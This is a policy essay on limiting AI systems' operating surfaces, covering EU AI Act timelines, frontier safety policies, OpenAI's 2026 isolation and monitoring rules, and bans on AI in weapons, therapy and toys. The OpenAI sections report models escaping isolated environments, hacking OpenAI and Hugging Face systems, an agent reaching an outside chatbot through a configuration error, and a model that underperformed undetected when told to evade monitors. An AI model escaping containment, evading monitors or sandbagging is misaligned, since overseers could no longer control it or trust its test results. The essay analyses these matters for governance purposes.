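Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. The right tier isn't always clear. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, assessed 106 business AI systems against the draft Act. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't classify the other 40%.

The final text and the draft guidelines may have resolved some of those cases. The study also measured how often one team was unsure, not whether different companies would reach the same answer. The Commission could test this by giving several companies identical descriptions of, say, 50 systems and comparing their classifications. It could then clarify the entries they disagreed about most.

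The EU database will help inspectors find only some of the systems that providers misclassify. A provider that claims the exemption for minor tasks must register, so an inspector can find the system and ask for the reasoning. But if a provider wrongly decides that its system isn't an Annex III use, it doesn't register, and an inspector may never hear of the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty for providers that claim the exemption, but Cooley notes that Parliament and the Council rejected the idea and simplified the form instead.

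### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in products. Parliament voted to postpone them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III uses.

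The main argument for the delay was that companies had no finished standards to follow. A provider of a recruitment tool, for example, would have had to show that its data and human oversight were adequate before there was an agreed way to measure either. The European Parliament and Council also blamed the slow appointment of national authorities and expected that keeping the original date would raise costs significantly.

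However, the delay leaves people without the Act's protection for longer in areas where lawmakers judged the risks significant. A job applicant whom an AI system ranks unfairly in early 2027 can't rely on these requirements, though discrimination and data-protection law still apply. The delay also gives companies less reason to prepare early, since those that met the first deadline paid for work their competitors could put off.

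The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards were ready, with a latest possible date. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which make planning easier. But if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

The delay lets more systems avoid the high-risk requirements even after those requirements start to apply. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market at that point, until their design changes significantly. The amendments moved the cutoff for this exemption from 2 August 2026 to the new start dates, which are 16 months later for Annex III uses and two years later for products. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model under the exemption. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2030 without meeting the requirements. Systems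 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Frequent updates may bring many software products under the rules sooner if authorities treat a new underlying model as a significant change. Lawmakers could have given companies the extra time and still kept the August 2026 cutoff, so that any system first sold after that date would have to comply once the standards were ready.

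## Cutting network and tool access as models grow more capable: AI companies' policies

The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models extra duties, but it doesn't specify which networks or machines those models may access. Some AI companies have begun to decide this for their own models. Their frontier safety policies commit them to adding safeguards when a model reaches set levels of dangerous ability. In autumn 2026, OpenAI stopped giving its most capable models live internet access during training.

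Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have one. Most are maximum-capability rules, and they focus on extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident in which a warehouse robot crushes one worker falls far below that threshold, so such a policy can't replace machine-safety law.

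### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's rules on hacking ability work in four steps.

1. The company sets thresholds. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. One way to reach "Critical" is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
2. It tests the model, using benchmarks and expert assessments, to find out the most it can do.
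3. It applies the safeguards for the threshold the model has reached. A High model needs protection against theft during development, and protection against misuse before release. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capability and another on its safeguards, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

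The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't define that standard. OpenAI can therefore end a halt by writing the standard itself, which became important when a model reached the threshold in 2026.

### Biosafety levels as a model

Anthropic took the idea for its original AI Safety Levels (ASLs) from the biosafety levels used in American biology laboratories, which run from 1 to 4. At level 1, staff can handle harmless microbes on an open bench. Tuberculosis bacteria usually require level 3, where air flows into the room from the corridor. Ebola requires level 4, where staff wear sealed suits or work through sealed cabinets. The level depends on the germ and on what the staff plan to do with it. Biosafety levels are therefore a kind of surface rule, since they match each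 danger to a type of room.

Anthropic's levels also matched each danger to the protections it required. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, the company had to apply its ASL-3 protections.

The comparison is imperfect, because a laboratory usually knows which microbe it has ordered, while a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the next threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

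Biosafety level 4 laboratories have detailed published rules. Anthropic never clearly defined its own level 4 standards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. A laboratory also tries to keep germs inside, whereas a developer sells access to its model and so can't rely on isolation alone.

### Three companies' policies compared

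| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.3, May 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.0, in use in December 2025 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
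| Thresholds | One or more for each danger | High and Critical for each danger | "Critical capability levels" for each danger |
| When to stop | No commitment to pause, but the company may choose to | Halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Sets conditions for halting release and development |

Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as the minimum capability a model needs to cause severe harm by a particular route. Its first level for weapons, as METR quotes it, refers to the additional harm expected compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. Fixed baselines like these stop a company from arguing that its model is harmless because rival models already offer the same help.

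### Which safeguards restrict a surface

| Safeguard | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Isolated computers, no live internet, fewer tools | The surface |
| Vetting customers who want advanced hacking or biology functions | Users |
| Training a model to refuse, and filtering requests and answers | Content |
| Encryption, staff clearances, approval by several people before anyone can copy the model | Theft of the model |
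| Monitoring the model's actions and reasoning | Nothing by itself, but it can trigger a stop |

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections consist of filters, access controls and security controls, so they mainly restrict content, limit who can use the model and prevent theft. They don't determine whether a customer may connect the model to a forklift. But preventing theft supports every limit on where a model may operate or which tools it may use, because a thief could run the model anywhere and give it any tool.

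Some capability thresholds also depend on what a model is connected to. In OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical threshold in biology by completing the whole process of making a biological threat, without human help, once someone connects it to the necessary equipment.

Anthropic's current policy covers "high-stakes sabotage", the danger that a model with wide access to sensitive systems could interfere with how the company trains or deploys later models. This danger depends heavily on access, which a rule limiting where models may operate would cut. Williams and Freund explain that, at this threshold, Anthropic instead commits to describing the model's capabilities and how the company monitors it.

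### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. A later update states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

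The company's main argument was that if it stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. The company has replaced its implied promise to pause with a published list of non-binding safety goals and a report, every three to six months, on the risk from its models. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant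 extra risk.

The new version also raised the first threshold for AI research. Previously, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The only remaining threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic made this change two weeks after saying it was increasingly difficult to rule out the lower threshold. It had already promised separate reports on sabotage risk for its stronger models, which may address some of the same risks, but the timing shows how easily a company can raise a threshold it is about to reach.

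Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3. They think dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking that promise would have attracted public scrutiny. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

On reflection they became more positive. The old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach a threshold, and they had already doubted that the company would pause. They think it better to admit this than to keep a promise that nobody will honour. They also value the risk reports, especially those on internal models, but point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. In April the company partly addressed this by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can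 appoint some of its directors, request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

### How OpenAI tightened network access

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced to measure the full risk. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't plan to release the main model involved, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

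OpenAI then suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It checked each type of work before letting that work resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that wasn't involved in the July incident. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's response, which included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and a pause in any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. A capability ceiling needs a margin for uncertainty, and OpenAI left one by acting before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level.

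OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time that OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The August rules also varied with the model's capability:

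| Model | Monitoring | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| At least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor | Reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools | Stronger isolation for work that runs code written by a model |
| Astra | Every use with tools | The strictest level |

This is a maximum-capability rule applied to a surface.

Monitoring begins with small detectors that read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep acting for about an hour after the system first detected a problem.

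### Releasing a model rated Critical

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally rated Astra Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had written the standard those safeguards had to meet. The company had delayed and restricted the model, but much of the work continued under stricter controls.

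OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the model's most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. Astra had needed OpenAI's strictest isolation in August, but was available to the public with tools in September. By then the company relied mainly on limits on users and content, along with monitoring.

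Its evidence for this was that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into prohibited hacking work, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations based on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but 8.5% of the trick requests still succeeded, and an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model and monitors the model's actions.

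Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break safety restrictions, but if a model can hide that it is underperforming on purpose, its test results are weaker grounds for widening its access.

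### Training without the live internet

In another incident, on 20 September, an agent running on a research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot during a search exercise. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. The work stopped about two and a half hours after that, a much longer delay than the August procedure allowed for the most serious alerts.

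OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. When it resumed, it barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Models now train on a stored copy of the web. On 18 November, OpenAI set out the ban as part of a three-stage scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
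|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own training to behave as intended, filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' tools and data | As for staff, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

The model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. The second stage is a large step because the model gains access to the internet and the company's own code at the same time. OpenAI tests the model partly by replaying past coding work. In one simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A more cautious scheme could open one network at a time, as California does when it lets driverless cars add one type of road at a time.

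The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function. If the control system fails, frontier models in research stop producing output. A regulator could require a similar design elsewhere, but a robot also needs a safe way to stop, since cutting its commands might make it drop a load.

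Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that complete isolation isn't feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. When OpenAI told its strongest models to try to escape their isolated environments, some succeeded. The company fixed the faults and shared the fixes with the makers of the open-source software involved. It says its monitoring has caught every attempt so far, but that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

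### What these limits cost

In August OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varied substantially with the type of work. For a small developer, that could be a reason to choose a weaker model that needs less supervision.

The company also describes "great cost and delays" to its research. Many Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August, and the company gave safety work priority in moving to the new systems. Training on a stored copy of the web also gives a model less practice with live services whose contents change while it works.

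OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including attempts to find and repair security flaws. The monitor could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking. Users of the company's chat and coding products might be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops for customers who build on the model through its programming interface. An operator who connected such a model to a factory would have to plan for these interruptions.

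### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, five months before OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software. This gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

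Anthropic restricted Mythos although no hacking threshold in its policy required it to. Version 3 of the policy had removed its references to hacking two months earlier, and the earlier policy hadn't made hacking a formal category either. A company can evidently be more cautious than its policy requires, but outsiders then have no published rule for judging its next decision.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. The second ability matters to defenders because they need to find a flaw before they can repair it. If other developers had kept to the earlier trend, restricting Mythos could have kept similar tools from becoming common for roughly seven months.

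On 9 June, Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so most customers could use the stronger model for ordinary work without getting all of its abilities. This method depends on recognising dangerous requests, and an attacker may be able to split one into several harmless-looking parts.

The same technique could be used to apply a surface rule without anyone judging each request. A water company might send every task that touches its control network to a weaker model and let staff use the stronger one for reports and planning. An inspector could check that the stronger model has no connection to the pumps.

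### How far to rely on the companies

The strongest argument for self-regulation is speed. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it and had already begun to restrict the model's network access. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers also know their systems better than regulators do, and few outsiders could have designed detectors that read Astra's internal activity. OpenAI also published some results that count against its own product, such as the decline in its ability to monitor Astra.

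But the companies choose the thresholds, conduct most of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research when it was having trouble ruling out that its models had reached the old one. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI banned live internet access only after two models had escaped their limits. Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

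Competition also makes it harder for one company to hold back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds, partly because a developer that slows down alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. Both companies have made a case for rules that also bind their rivals.

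California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but developers define their own thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to cover their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says its main policy includes internal practices that go beyond current law, so a court may not be able to hold the company to all of them.

A regulator could leave the engineering to the companies but control when the rules change. It could require each developer to publish the standard for its highest threshold before any of its models reaches that threshold. It could also require a developer that later loosens the threshold to judge models already in testing by the old one. In August 2026, these requirements would have let outsiders compare Astra's safeguards with a standard OpenAI wrote before it had a model waiting for release.

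## Closing a surface altogether: weapons, nuclear launch, therapy and toys

OpenAI's tightest rules on network access applied only to its most capable models. Some laws and bills instead close a surface to all AI systems, however capable they are, as the EU AI Act does for certain uses. Lawmakers have three main reasons for these bans, and the reason determines whether a ban should end as systems improve.

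| Reason for the ban | Example | Should better systems end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could undo the harm | Launching a nuclear weapon | No |
| A human must be answerable | Deciding to kill someone in war | No |
| The system isn't reliable enough yet | Talking to a child through a toy | Yes, once it passes a suitable test |

Irreversible harm alone doesn't justify a ban. Regulators let surgical robots mill bone, which nobody can put back, because a mistake injures only one patient, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. An AI system might in principle make fewer such mistakes than a president, but nobody could prove it, because no operating record would be long enough to establish the rate of such a rare failure.

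The second reason is accountability, which matters however accurate the system is. A court can try an officer and voters can remove a president, but neither can do anything comparable to a program. However, this reason may only justify requiring a named person to answer for the system. In Utah's pilots, for example, every AI prescription carries a licensed physician's name.

### Nuclear launch

The United States first put a policy on AI and nuclear weapons into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of that year's defence act, quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section's title, as listed in the AI law database entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* from AGORA, calls it a "sense of Congress",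 which usually expresses a position without creating an enforceable duty.

A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't set up any inspections to check that this happens. An analysis from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign-policy network, calls the emphasis on human control a modest but significant way into wider arms-control talks.

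Section 1638 leaves much of the nuclear system open to AI. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that AI may still support early warning and communications. Allowing these uses weakens the ban. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If AI software had combined the satellite data into a single confident warning, a human would still have made the decision, but with less chance of spotting the error. The Pentagon had gone further in its 2022 nuclear review, promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

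Congress is considering a stricter rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would categorically prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Gillibrand would. By mid-October the House had passed its own version of the act, while the Senate version was still the committee's draft, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

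Neither section 1638 nor the Senate draft's launch ban depends on how well AI performs, and neither should. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), which summarises another bill with a launch ban, argues that some decisions must stay human "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". A country whose submarines could still retaliate after a surprise attack also gives up little by accepting a launch ban. A country without such a force might want automatic retaliation, so it would give up more.

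### What the Pentagon's directive requires

American policy does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon, without approving each target.

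The directive also requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. The main exemptions are:

- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected;
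- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles, when there is little time to react;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at its own ship can avoid the senior review if a sailor supervises it, but a drone that searches for enemy soldiers and attacks them by itself needs the review. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment also triggers a new review.

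The directive is therefore mainly a minimum-competence rule, although its central phrase also reflects the idea that people must be responsible. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises it for leaving "appropriate levels" of judgment unclear and for making it easier to keep developing autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, so an agent that chose which computers to attack would need no approval under it. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on autonomous-weapon waivers among the notable AI measures in the 2026 defence act.

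On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The Senate draft would put the directive's review process into law and require a way to intervene, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures. Much of that text comes from a bill by Senators Coons and Reed. The version published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require that operators be able to shut down a deployed system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. The committee also adopted a provision from Senator Kelly on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. This provision needs the shutdown requirement, because an officer can't fairly be held responsible for a weapon that nobody could have stopped.

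### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. An expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a ban. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and in December 2024 its members voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks, with Russia among those against. But it can't bind countries to a ban.

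The United States has made "appropriate levels of human judgment" central to its position in these talks, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. The first prohibition would cover fewer weapons as they became more predictable, but the second would not shrink, because the Red Cross objects to machines making life-and-death decisions, however accurate they are.

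### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become critical for national defence, but argued that today's frontier models are "not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary safeguards don't exist. He objected to surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, so a more reliable model wouldn't remove that objection.

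The Pentagon's main argument was about who makes military decisions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, said it had proposed that the military call it in real time to request an exception. Such a call could be unworkable during an attack. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later argued that operational control belongs to the president and the military, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

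On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The court also found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The company's limits were purely contractual, and it couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting three days before the order. The court stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose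 another supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to that concern and upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in operations. The dissenting judge thought the law didn't cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

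Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Anthropic argued that the models weren't ready, while the Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide. Both could be right. Anthropic's limit on weapons is fairly clear because it depends on whether a human takes part in selecting and attacking targets. But Amodei didn't specify in his statement what test a model would have to pass before the company lifted the limit. A law could set that test and have an independent body run it, so that neither the supplier nor the commander who wants the weapon would decide whether it was ready.

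### Therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy to the public. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and the law limits how they may use AI:

| A therapist may use AI to | A therapist may not let AI |
|---|---|
| Schedule appointments and handle billing | Hold therapeutic conversations with clients |
| Keep notes, with the client's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions | Make therapeutic decisions by itself |
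| Draft a treatment plan, if the therapist reviews and approves it | Detect a client's emotions or mental state |

The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each violation. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy are exempt.

The rule is clear inside a therapist's office but much less clear outside it. A company can label a chatbot a wellness product and let it discuss sadness and sleep, much as it could use that label to avoid medical-device law. People can also tell a general-purpose chatbot about their depression, even though its maker never offered it as therapy. The law could therefore keep a carefully tested therapy program off the market while people use untested alternatives.

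There is some evidence that the ban will deny people a useful service. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), at Dartmouth College, ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and users improved more than people on a waiting list. For someone who can't afford a therapist or find one nearby, the alternative to a chatbot may be no treatment.

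But a waiting list is a weak comparison, since almost any regular attention might help. Staff also monitored the conversations for signs of danger, and trials of this size can't rule out rare but serious harms. The evidence therefore supports a supervised pilot better than unrestricted sale.

Illinois's law has no provision for either. Its supporters argued that people deserve care from qualified professionals, an argument that combines concerns about reliability and accountability. Neither concern requires a permanent ban on every program. The state could address reliability by admitting programs that pass clinical trials and reliably refer suicidal users to a person, and accountability by requiring a licensed clinician to take responsibility for each patient.

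### Toys and companion chatbots

In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, had discussed sexual topics with testers and told them where to find matches. Two months later the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867, which would ban the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for four years to give regulators time to write safety standards.

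A toy is easier to identify than therapy, and an inspector can buy one and talk to it. The difficult cases are ordinary devices that children also use. California's existing law on companion chatbots exempts some voice-assistant speakers. If the toy ban used the same definition, it might prohibit a model in a teddy bear but allow the same model in one of those speakers.

The bill's ban ends on a set date, which prevents it from becoming permanent through neglect. But the date doesn't depend on whether the toys are safe, so the ban could end while they still gave dangerous answers, or keep a safe toy off the market for years. A bill could instead allow a toy to be sold once it passed a published test, and require lawmakers to review the ban by a fixed date even if no toy had passed.

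An AI toy that never says anything dangerous might still take the place of a child's friends, and a more capable toy might do so more effectively. A child-safety standard would therefore need both tests of the toy's answers and evidence from children who had used it for months, including how much they slept and played with others.

Federal proposals cover software as well as toys. The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for anyone under 18 and require chatbot providers to verify users' ages. Its definition of a companion depends on whether a chatbot is designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic conversation. That clearly covers an app that sells virtual girlfriends, but it is harder to apply to a homework assistant with a warm manner. As introduced, the bill contains no test that would exempt a safer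 companion from the ban. The CHAT Act, which Senator Husted introduced in September 2025, would instead let minors use companions with a parent's consent.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued against a broad ban in October 2025 when he vetoed a different bill, AB 1064. The bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom supported its aim but feared that it could amount to a total ban on minors' use of such tools, at a time when teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. Almost any chatbot that can talk freely is capable of saying something harmful, so a provider might never be able to show that its product qualified. An exit condition is useful only if a good product can meet it, so a regulator could instead set a maximum rate of harmful answers under realistic and hostile testing,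 and tighten it as systems improved.

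## Enforcing the limits

A limit on where AI may operate works only if someone can notice a breach and stop it. Who can do that depends on the point at which the law applies the limit. California, for example, could enforce its proposed ban on chatbot toys by having inspectors remove them from shops, but it would have much more trouble stopping a parent from putting a phone with the same chatbot inside an ordinary teddy bear.

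| Point | Who can check | How a breach shows | What someone can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | A regulator or test laboratory | The product does something its approval excludes | A feature, through an update |
| Seller | Customs and market inspectors | An unapproved product is on sale | Stock that nobody has bought yet |
| Model host | The host, or an auditor who can read its logs | A customer asks for a barred model or function | An account, a tool or the whole model |
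| Network | Whoever runs the firewall | Traffic goes to an unlisted address | The connection |
| Operator | A site inspector or an insurer | Wiring or settings differ from the approved ones | The machine |
| User | Usually only the operator | Misuse, often after the harm | The user's access |

The model host, a company that runs a model on its own servers for customers, can enforce limits fastest because it knows which model is answering and can close an account at once. But it sees only the data that passes through its servers. A command to move an arm 20 cm looks the same whether the arm belongs to a simulator or a surgical robot, and Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. A law could require operators to register each surface and use a separate access key for each. The host could then refuse to connect a barred model to that surface's key, and an inspector could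 compare the host's list of keys with the machines on the site.

The operator has the most control over the setting where an AI system runs, and often the most to gain from breaking the rule. A hospital's firewall log is weak evidence of compliance if the hospital can edit it, so the log should also go to someone outside the hospital. A second point of enforcement helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. A site's firewall adds little protection to a host's filter if the same contractor made the same mistake when configuring both.

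### Remote identification and geofencing

Drones are the best practical example of enforcement because regulators have tried both making them broadcast their identity and making them automatically stay out of forbidden areas.

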